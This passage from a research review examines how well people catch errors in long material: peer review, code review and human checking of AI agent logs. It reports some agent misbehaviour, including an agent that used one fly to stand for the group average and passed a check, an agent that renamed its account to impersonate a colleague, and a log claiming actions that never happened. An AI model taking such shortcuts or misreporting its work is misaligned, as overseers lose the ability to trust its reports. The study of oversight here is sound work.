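Journal refereeing is closer to overseeing AI reports, because referees have to find flaws in long technical arguments. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a 2008 experiment in which Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. There were 607 reviewers, and the papers reported randomized trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. On average, reviewers found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors,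 or roughly 30%.

As in the earlier example of documents with several flaws, a reviewer who misses most errors is still likely to notice at least one. When a paper contains nine errors, the probability is about 96%, so many reviewers may have seen enough to doubt it.

If all reviewers had noticed errors independently and at the same rate, the standard deviation for the first paper would have been about 1.4 errors. It was 1.9, so some reviewers were probably more thorough than others. Some may also have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to recommend rejection, in which case the average understates how many they could detect. Software researchers also use planted bugs to measure code review, and they too have to consider what reviewers noticed but didn't write down.

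Real shortcomings seem no easier to find than planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. Reporting deficiencies, such as not explaining how patients were assigned to treatments, don't always mean the trial was flawed, and reviewers may have thought some weren't worth mentioning.

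Training peer reviewers has helped little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomized trials of workshops, self-study materials, mentoring or feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers in total. On average, trained reviewers wrote no better reports than untrained reviewers, though the trials differed considerably and the margin of error was wide. In the one trial that recorded time, trained reviewers spent about 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers about 109. The combined result is based on ratings of the reports, which might miss a small improvement in the number of errors found.

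These experiments did not compare short papers with long ones, or experts with outsiders. Some observational evidence suggests that the reviewer's background matters. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that editors gave higher ratings to reviews by people trained in statistics or epidemiology, while short courses had no lasting effect. Years of training in research methods may help even if a short course doesn't. But editors may also have been impressed by statistical comments they couldn't check, and their ratings don't measure whether those reviewers would have caught more of the planted errors.

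## Experiments and project records in code review

A colleague usually reviews a programmer's change before it goes into a shared project. The reviewer sees the old and new code side by side, attaches comments to particular lines, and approves the change or asks for corrections. On the website GitHub, a change proposed for review is a *pull request*. According to Bacchelli (2022), Microsoft and Google review most of their code changes, and developers merged 170 million pull requests on GitHub in 2021.

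Code review is useful for studying the effects of length because lines of code are easy to count and researchers can plant unambiguous bugs. Projects also keep years of records showing who commented on what. But those records don't list the defects that reviewers missed, so studies that use them rely on substitutes such as comments and later bug fixes.

### Comments on large changes

Dos Santos and Nunes, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Peer Code Review in Distributed Software Development*, analyzed 8,329 reviews from a company that was building an operating system for network routers and switches. Larger changes received far fewer comments per line, and a smaller share of the invited reviewers took part. The table shows four of their 13 size groups. The fourth column is a rough estimate that multiplies the average comment rate by the middle of each size range:

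| Lines changed | Reviews | Comments per 100 lines | Comments per change (estimate) | Invited reviewers taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–40 | 716 | 15.3 | 5 | 82% |
| 101–200 | 762 | 4.3 | 6 | 75% |
| 401–600 | 371 | 1.5 | 8 | 72% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 282 | 0.8 | 12 | 67% |

Part of the decline comes from measuring comments per 100 lines. According to the extended version of the paper (2018), a vote to approve or reject a change counts as a comment. A one-line change with one approval and no other comments therefore scores 100, while a 300-line change with the same response scores 0.33. The smallest changes, of up to 20 lines, averaged 99.3.

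Large changes may also contain more lines that need no comment. If a programmer renames a function that appears on 200 lines, all of those lines change, but a reviewer who dislikes the new name only has to say so once. In *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction*, Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018) looked for code that reviewers at a German software company could safely skip. They estimated that reviewers could skip 23% of the changed lines of Java code and lose only about 1% of their remarks.

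That estimate counts reviewers' comments, not defects, so if reviewers had always skimmed certain kinds of code, that code would have few comments even if it had many defects. And skipping 23% of the lines could explain only a small part of the drop from 15.3 comments per 100 lines to 0.8, unless such lines make up a much larger share of large changes.

The number of defects that reviewers find also doesn't show whether review becomes less reliable as changes get longer. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* examined the archives of six large projects, where reviewers found more defects in larger changes. In the paper on their working-memory experiment, Baum and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger changes contain more defects, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a 100-line change has two defects and reviewers catch 60% of them, while a 500-line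 change has ten and they catch 35%. On average, they find 1.2 defects and miss 0.8 in the small change, and find 3.5 and miss 6.5 in the large one.

Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, found that the size of the material had only a limited influence on how many defects reviewers detected. The effort reviewers spent preparing mattered more, but size had little influence on that effort either. If longer material contained more defects, and reviewers spent about as long on it and found about as many, they must have caught a smaller share, as the model of limited time predicts.

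Baum and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Raz and Yaung, which found that inspectors caught a higher share of defects when their workload was smaller. The study covered inspections of software designs, so it is only indirect evidence about code.

### The same kind of defect in small and large changes

Planted defects allow a more direct test. In the working-memory experiment, 50 people, nearly all of them professional software developers, reviewed three changes to a text editor. They had no time limit. These are the averages:

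| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Minutes spent | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Seconds per line | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

The defects in the large changes may have been harder to find. To allow for this, Baum and colleagues compared one type of defect that appeared in both the small change and change A, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, the function moved a column from one position to another, but the call supplied the destination first. Reviewers found this defect 76% of the time. They found the two similar defects in change A between 32% and 40% of the time, depending on the defect and on whether they reviewed change A before or after change B.

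Reviewers missed more of these defects in the larger change, but there are several possible reasons. They spent much less time per line on it, even though nobody was rushing them, which is consistent with stopping when further checking no longer seems worth the time. However, reviewers spent more than twice as long per line on change B as on change A and found the same share of defects. Change A mostly moved existing code, while change B had more complicated logic, so line count was a poor measure of the work each required.

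Fatigue probably explains little of the difference in how often reviewers found the swapped arguments. The small change always came first, so reviewers may have been more tired when they reached the large ones, but they found the swapped arguments about as often when change A came last as when it came second. Fatigue may have mattered more for other defects. Overall, people spent about a third less time on their second large review than on their first, and found 3.0 defects on average instead of 3.7.

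The distance between related pieces of code is harder to rule out as an explanation, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for it. In the small change, the faulty call came right after the function it referred to, so reviewers could compare the two easily. If the related pieces were further apart in change A, some of the apparent effect of size may be due to distance.

The link with working memory gives some support to the idea that combining distant pieces of code is a separate difficulty, but it was weak. Among the 45 people who took a memory test, scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the number of defects found that required combining several pieces of code, and −0.01 with the number of other defects found. Some people with high scores still found few defects of the first kind. Time spent reviewing correlated more strongly with finding those defects, at 0.44.

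Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that the catch rate fell more in larger changes for people with lower memory scores, as it should have if overloaded memory explained the drop. With so few people, they could easily have missed such a difference. They say they can't tell whether reviewers were overloaded or just less motivated.

The experiment may underestimate the effect of size on ordinary reviewers. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, only 50 finished all three, and those who dropped out had done worse on the small one. The planted defects were also unusually common. One participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Reviewers may be less willing to object when defects are rarer, just as people in laboratory searches are less willing to report a target when targets are rare.

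### How many lines to review at once

Guides for programmers often recommend small changes. According to Baum and colleagues, this advice generally comes from interviews with developers and observations of how they work, not from controlled measurements of what they miss.

Many developers seem willing to review more than the guides suggest. In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) asked 75 engineers for the largest review they considered acceptable. The median answer was 800 lines, which they describe as roughly ten times what existing guidelines suggest. The survey measured what engineers will tolerate, which may be much more than they can check well. In the experiment, reviewers missed about two-thirds of the defects in changes of 233 and 490 lines.

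However, the experiment doesn't support any particular limit, such as 200 or 400 lines. It included nothing between 31 and 233 lines, so it can't show where reviewers' performance starts to drop or whether there is a threshold. In the records that dos Santos and Nunes analyzed, comments per line declined from the smallest changes onward, with no sudden drop at a few hundred lines.

A limit on lines could also encourage people to split changes in unhelpful places. If one half of a change calls a function and the other half defines it, reviewers who see the halves separately are less likely to notice arguments in the wrong order. Separating unrelated edits makes more sense, and *The effects of change decomposition on code review* tests that approach.

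### Files shown later

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and Bacchelli reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews. If their attention fades as they read, they could be less likely to notice a defect in a file whose name comes later in the alphabet.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues looked for this pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether the file contained only tests. But the files were listed alphabetically, not randomly, and programmers may tend to give important files names that come early in the alphabet. Such files could deserve more comments.

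The researchers avoided this problem in their experiment by renaming the files to change their order. They asked 106 people to review five short files and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants saw these two files in swapped positions.

One defect was a missing boundary case. Customers at membership level 2 were supposed to get a discount, but the code gave it only from level 3. The other was a missing "break", an instruction to leave a list of cases once one of them applies. Without it, the program doubled the shipping cost for British customers. Participants found the defects this often:

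| | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The effect of position was statistically significant for the boundary case (p = 0.011) but not for the missing "break" (p = 0.35). With this many participants, the two measured effects could differ by chance even if the true effects were the same, so the results don't show that position matters only for the first kind of defect.

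Participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Yet about three-quarters thought that file position had not affected whether they found each defect. The whole change had fewer than 300 lines, so attention can evidently fade even in a fairly small change.

Two 2026 papers by Rahman, Codabux and Roy continue this work. Both draw on 182 open-source projects, but they describe separate studies. The first, *Breaking the Alphabet*, surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. The survey did not measure whether they actually missed any.

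The second study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026), examined the records of 330,343 pull requests. It counted a file as having a "latent bug" if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a latent bug, compared with 61.5% of files in position 30. The correlation between position and latent bugs was only 0.022, and it was statistically significant because the sample was so large.

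Even this small difference may have little to do with file order. A file can be in position 30 only if the pull request has at least 30 files, so comparing early and late positions partly means comparing small and large pull requests. The measure of bugs is also crude. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions of their changes, and a fix may correct a problem unrelated to the previous change. More than half of the files counted as having a latent bug, which seems too many to blame on reviewers.

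But a real effect of position could be hard to see in such noisy data. Reviewers also don't always follow the list. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of more than 23,000 pull requests in which comments didn't follow alphabetical order in 44.6% of cases. The weak result therefore doesn't contradict the experiment, but it gives no reason to think that reordering files would prevent many bugs.

Both papers also overstate the experiment's result. They report that reviewers were 64% less likely to find defects in the last file, or 64% more likely to find them in the first. The 64% applies only to the boundary-case defect, and it is a reduction in the *odds* of finding it (the number of participants who found it divided by the number who didn't). The share of participants who found it fell from 61% to 36%, a reduction of about 41%.

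*Does Order Matter?* also reports a surprising result about pull request size. Latent bug rates were above 60% for pull requests with two or three files and above 59% for those with more than 20, but only 35.1% for those with ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overwhelm them. They may be right, but unusual habits in a few projects could also explain such a sharp dip, and the measure is too crude to justify recommending ten files.

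The results on comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. If this rate holds throughout, a file in a 20-file pull request has about one-fifth the odds of receiving a comment as a file in a two-file pull request.

Files with latent bugs were slightly more likely to have received comments. Rahman and colleagues conclude that attention from reviewers doesn't necessarily prevent defects. But complicated files probably attract both comments and bugs, so they might have had even more bugs without review. Many comments also have purposes other than finding bugs. The paper cites earlier work in which 75% of the defects found in code review would have made the software harder to develop further rather than stopping it from working.

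### Knowledge of the code

Neither experiment used code that the participants already knew. No participant in the working-memory experiment had contributed to the text editor, and Fregnan and colleagues wrote new code for theirs. Someone who had worked on the editor for years might remember the correct order of a function's arguments and notice a mistake without looking anything up, so the size effect could be smaller for them. People who review an AI agent's changes to a program they barely know are in much the same position as the participants.

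In these experiments, general experience was not a good substitute for knowledge of the particular code. Professional experience had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of defects found in the working-memory experiment, while experience with the programming language had almost none (0.04). In the *First Come First Served* experiment, neither kind of experience predicted whether people found either defect, nor did experience of code review. Both studies relied on volunteers, many of them experienced, so they provide little evidence about beginners.

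Field studies give some evidence that familiarity helps. The extended version of the dos Santos and Nunes paper cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues at a large company, where reviewers' comments became more useful during their first year there and then stopped improving. New employees may have been learning the code, but they may also have been learning the company's standards or how to word a comment. Reviewers from other teams commented less than the author's teammates, but their comments were slightly more useful. They presumably knew the code less well, though authors may have invited them for their special expertise.

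The number of comments is a poor guide to reviewers' knowledge. In the dos Santos and Nunes records, reviews involving two of the company's sites averaged 69 comments per 100 lines, compared with 46 for single-site reviews. Dos Santos and Nunes think the difference arose because the sites had different technical skills. Reviewers from the other site may have noticed problems that local colleagues overlooked, or they may have asked more questions because they didn't understand the code.

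Finding a security flaw can require knowledge that even an experienced programmer lacks. For example, a program might insert whatever a user types directly into a database command. This would work for ordinary names and addresses, but an attacker could type text that the database treats as an instruction to delete records. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack could read the line many times without objecting, even if it were the only line in the change. Reviewers didn't need such knowledge to find the defects in the two experiments, such as swapped arguments and missing boundary cases, so the catch rates may overstate how often reviewers find security flaws.

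## How well people check the work of AI agents

A code reviewer can usually judge a change by reading the finished code, but the finished work may not be enough to judge what an AI agent did. An agent can delete a file, rely on a doubtful website or skip part of an analysis and still return something that looks complete. To find out what happened, someone has to read the *trajectory*, the record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned.

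### What a trajectory contains

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a typical transcript includes the task instructions, the agent's comments as it works, its calls to tools, and what the tools returned. The Institute gave 71 hacking exercises to agents based on nine models, which produced 6,390 transcripts, ten for each combination of model and exercise. Many were as long as a novel. At 250 words a minute, reading one transcript of 80,000 words would take more than five hours. If only a tenth of the transcripts were that long, reading those would take about 3,400 hours.

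The transcripts show that one agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A success rate would count these attempts as ordinary failures, although the agents might have been able to do the exercises.

AI agents can leave a long record even when the question is simple. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a run in which Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words.

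Much of a long record may be unimportant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer could skim the 81 turns but would have to notice those two actions.

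### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. The participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps in text alongside screenshots.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online cart ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers. Ten of twelve attempts at the hardest task, working out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to an aquarium, also ended with the wrong result.

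In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, an assumption that affected the price.

In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the mistake, because the log was wrong.

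These results measure how well a person and an agent did together, not how often the person caught the agent's errors. Someone could notice the estimated price and still fail to find the real one. People were also handling several tasks at once, and might have checked a single task more carefully.

The second study asked people to judge finished runs, which comes closer to measuring detection. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order, a cited summary explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still open the full log. They gave the right verdict this often:

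| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| On wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| On correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each summary had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. Judging from the percentages, there were also only 23 verdicts on wrong answers for each summary, so the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification has a margin of error of about 28 points.

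People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can sensibly open a museum's price page and then read the wrong row of the table. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, which doesn't show such mistakes.

For the third study, the researchers kept the full log and added a specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement. The researchers wrote these notes by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed in the log that it had met a requirement, people saw a green check mark.

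Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong, and people had a loose limit of five minutes for each. The paper reports overall accuracy, and its averages also reveal the number of verdicts of each kind:

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
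| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy had an effect size of only 0.18. Effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and the researchers call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that they rejected only with the original display.

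With the redesigned display, people were faster when they caught a wrong answer (effect size −0.65) and more confident in their verdict when they missed one (effect size 0.85). Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for speed, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, and the interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. Each comparison also uses only the trials where people caught the error or only those where they missed it, and people may have caught different errors with each display.

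Participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have narrowed the differences in results. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so the redesign might help more, or mislead more, when people rely on the display alone. A company that tested such a display by asking users how confident they felt would probably conclude that it worked.

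### Silent defects in short programs

People also miss many errors when an agent's work is short. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent, each requiring a single function. The agent's code was right in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

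In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not expose the error, but testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a recorded outcome, or 39%. The other 43 attempts broke down at different points:

| Where the attempt broke down | Attempts |
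|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, people never tested a specific risk, although most of them ran the code again or asked the agent to check its own work. A manager who counted these actions would have seen plenty of oversight. In five other failures, people misread evidence that was on their screens, so persuading people to run more tests would not have prevented every failure.

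Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The choice of defects mattered at least as much. The share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the billing task, so the overall figure of 39% could have been much higher or lower with other defects.

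Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, confidence averaged 4.12 after a failure and 4.30 after a success. Time spent was a better indicator of success, at 5.8 minutes for failures and 10.8 for successes, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect rather than finding it.

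People improved after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made additional checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of attempts), but in the second they more often produced evidence of the defect and recognized it. The improvement may be due to practice as well as feedback.

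Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative. It would fit the laboratory finding that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. The agent's code was defective in two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment, so programmers who work with a more reliable agent may be less suspicious and miss more defects.

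### Finding the step where a run failed

The participants in these studies had to decide whether something was wrong, but researchers who want to improve agents often know that a run has failed and need to find out where. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts on AI agents examined 184 logs from teams of agents that had failed to answer a question, and identified the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

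The study calls a mistake in a failed run decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts. The experts had to judge this from the log, so they were in effect predicting the outcome of a run that never took place.

The work took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had failed to find something on a website, for example, an expert had to visit the site to check whether the information was there. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, discussed those until everyone was persuaded, then checked one another's work. Because the final labels are a consensus, the study does not show how often three people working independently would choose the same step.

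Annotators can agree closely on the type of failure. Wang and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.88 for three annotators who used the MAST project's fixed list of failure types, though this figure comes from only 15 logs. Agreement on the exact step is probably lower, as it was among the physicists who checked AI solutions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how log length affects AI readers, but not how it affects people. The AI readers were much worse at finding the step in longer logs and almost never found it in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

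The study by Wang and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. They had the AI model Claude find the earliest fault in 88 of the same runs. Its choice was within one step of the human label in 66% of the short logs (typically nine steps) and 45% of the long ones (typically 33). At first sight, this suggests that people, AI or both become less reliable as logs get longer.

But two choices are more likely to fall within one step of each other by chance in a short log. Two random choices would do so about 31% of the time in a log of nine steps and 9% of the time in a log of 33. (The probability for n steps is (3n − 2)/n².) Correcting for chance as kappa does gives 0.51 for the short logs and 0.40 for the long ones, a much smaller difference. The original gap of 21 points also has a margin of error of about 22 points, because there were only 59 short logs and 29 long ones. The long logs came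 from a different team of agents, and the decisive error is not always the earliest fault.

Some of the experts' labels may also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of the 58 longer runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these 25 runs, the experts blamed an agent other than the coordinator. That agent may have made a serious mistake earlier, but the experts had to name an agent and a step, so their labels couldn't show that the software supplied the answer.

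Claude's annotations also suggest why these logs are hard to check. In the typical run, the fault occurred about 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible only after about another 67% of the run. A reviewer would have to trace the wrong answer back through most of the log, or remember an early assumption long enough to notice that a later step relied on it.

In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Claude annotated, something in the log contradicted the error before the run ended. If the annotations are right, there was usually evidence of the error for an attentive reader to find. The researchers say the obvious next step is for people to check a sample of these annotations.

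### Oversight in ordinary work

People in experiments know that someone is testing them. For a more realistic picture, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, most of them daily. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. Most never chose to read its reasoning, and those who looked at its log only skimmed it. The researchers suggest this was partly because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers instead looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

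The developers put more effort into reviewing the finished code, but found it difficult because there was a lot of it and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. After asking the agent to fix one problem, they also felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. For a 500-line program, the first review and three rounds of corrections could mean reading 2,000 lines, so a measure of length that counts only the final program would miss three-quarters of the reading.

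How much developers checked depended on what the code was for. One read every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, much as people in the web experiments accepted answers because the process looked reasonable.

The developers interviewed were experienced and worked in well-resourced organizations, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to have more trouble. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so habits may have changed since. The interviews also can't measure how many errors the developers missed, because people can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

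Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory gives examples of errors that are easy to miss. Researchers there were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory analysis. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speed of each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group.

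That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. For example, if five flies move at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimeters per second, the average is 6. Using only the middle fly also gives 6, but using only the slowest gives 2. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined the record of how the agent had reached its result. Catching it also required knowledge of the field, because a reviewer had to know that the laboratory calculates averages fly by fly.

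Knowledge of the field can also save a reviewer from reading the whole record. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher started with a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong with the data. Knowing how flies walk lets a reviewer check this in seconds, when they might otherwise have to follow every calculation.

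A different error could leave the same graph looking plausible. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes, and the program would still run without errors. A quick expert check therefore depends on how well the expert guesses what might go wrong. These are individual cases from one laboratory and do not show how common such errors are.

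Organizations can also limit how much an agent does before someone checks its work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents and an analysis of 86 systems in regular use or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agent, 74% used human reviewers.

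Many reviewers therefore probably checked much shorter runs than the novel-length transcripts at the AI Security Institute. However, the survey counted steps rather than words, and a single step can return a long web page. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own events and professional networks, and they answered between July and October 2025. Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default in Claude Code, so people may now intervene less often.

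Pan and colleagues also found that reviewers may wait a long time to learn whether they were right. One team's agent helped clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and people discovered its mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. The programmers in the silent-defect experiment saw their results after three tasks and did better afterwards, but people who review insurance requests may never get comparable feedback. The survey shows that organizations rely heavily on human checking, but it doesn't measure how accurate that checking is.

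### The missing experiment on length

None of these studies varies the length of a trajectory for human auditors while keeping the error the same. The web studies used different tasks with different errors, and the programming study used only short tasks.

Comparing the short and long logs that agents happen to produce would not show how length alone affects people's ability to check them, because an error can make a log longer. An agent that has gone wrong may repeat the same failed action many times, and Wang and colleagues note that this can turn a 20-operation task into one with 80. The repetition might also make the failure easier to notice.

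The tests suggested earlier for documents could be adapted to trajectories. Researchers could take a 20-step trajectory that contains a known error, add 80 steps of sound work without changing the error or the evidence against it, and randomly assign auditors to the short or long version. The extra steps would come before the error in some long versions, and between the error and the evidence against it in others.

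Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. If auditors caught the error 60% of the time in the short version and 40% in the long one, researchers would need about 95 auditors for each version, each judging one flawed run, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test of the redesigned display had 12 participants, who gave 24 verdicts on wrong answers with each display.

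## Trials of dividing the material into smaller parts

If people judge short material better than long material, an obvious remedy is *decomposition*, which means splitting the long material into parts, judging each part separately, and combining the results into an overall verdict.

Splitting the material, judging the parts and combining the verdicts each rely on an assumption. Splitting assumes that each flaw lies within a single part, because nobody will notice a contradiction between page 4 and page 31 if different people read those pages. Judging assumes that each part contains enough information for a correct verdict and that the reviewer knows the subject, since a chemistry report still requires knowledge of chemistry after it is cut into paragraphs. Combining assumes a rule that preserves the important verdicts. An average can hide one disastrous part among many good ones, while rejecting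 the whole after any objection makes a mistaken rejection more likely as the number of parts grows.

### Scoring summaries clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of scoring 120 summaries of roughly 200 words each. Some described the plots of science fiction stories, which averaged about 5,200 words, and others described biomedical articles, which averaged about 3,100. Annotators checked the summaries for factual errors, meaning statements that the source contradicted or did not support.

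In one method, three annotators each gave the whole summary a single rating. In the other, the researchers cut the sentences into short units, often clauses, and three annotators marked each unit as faithful or unfaithful. The summary's score was the share of units marked faithful. The table gives the standard deviation of the annotators' scores, on a 100-point scale:

| | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
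|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Annotators' scores were much closer together when they judged clauses instead of whole summaries. The two methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, but clause scores estimated each system's quality more precisely from the same number of summaries.

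Some of this improvement arises because averaging many verdicts cancels out random differences. Judging from the researchers' figures for shorter texts, a story summary probably had about 23 clauses. If three annotators marked these at random, each with an 80% chance of calling a clause faithful, they would agree about which clauses were wrong only by chance. Yet their scores would typically have a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, about the same as the researchers measured.

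In a separate test with planted errors, the real annotators' chance-corrected agreement on individual clauses was 0.71, so they were not guessing. But the smaller spread in the main comparison doesn't by itself show that they agreed about where the errors were. It also doesn't show that they were right, because that comparison had no answer key.

The largest improvement, for the story summaries, is the hardest to interpret because Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary ratings from an earlier study with different annotators. Their own annotators, who rated individual clauses, also saw highlighted passages in the source, which may have affected their scores. For the biomedical summaries, the researchers collected both sets of scores themselves, and the improvement was smaller.

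The scoring method gave every clause equal weight. A 20-clause summary with one false clause scores 95, whether the error is the color of a spaceship or a claim that a drug cured patients it killed. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others. Their experiment also covered only factual errors, so a summary that left out the main finding could still score 100.

Annotators can save time by judging a random sample of clauses. When researchers used only half the clauses, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores based on all of them, but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. Some of that correlation was guaranteed because the full set included the sampled half.

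Sampling is riskier when errors are rare. If a summary contains one false clause, a reviewer who checks a random half of the summary has a 50% chance of skipping that clause. Three reviewers who check independently chosen random halves would all skip it one time in eight, but together they would do one and a half times the work of one full check.

### The source still has to be read

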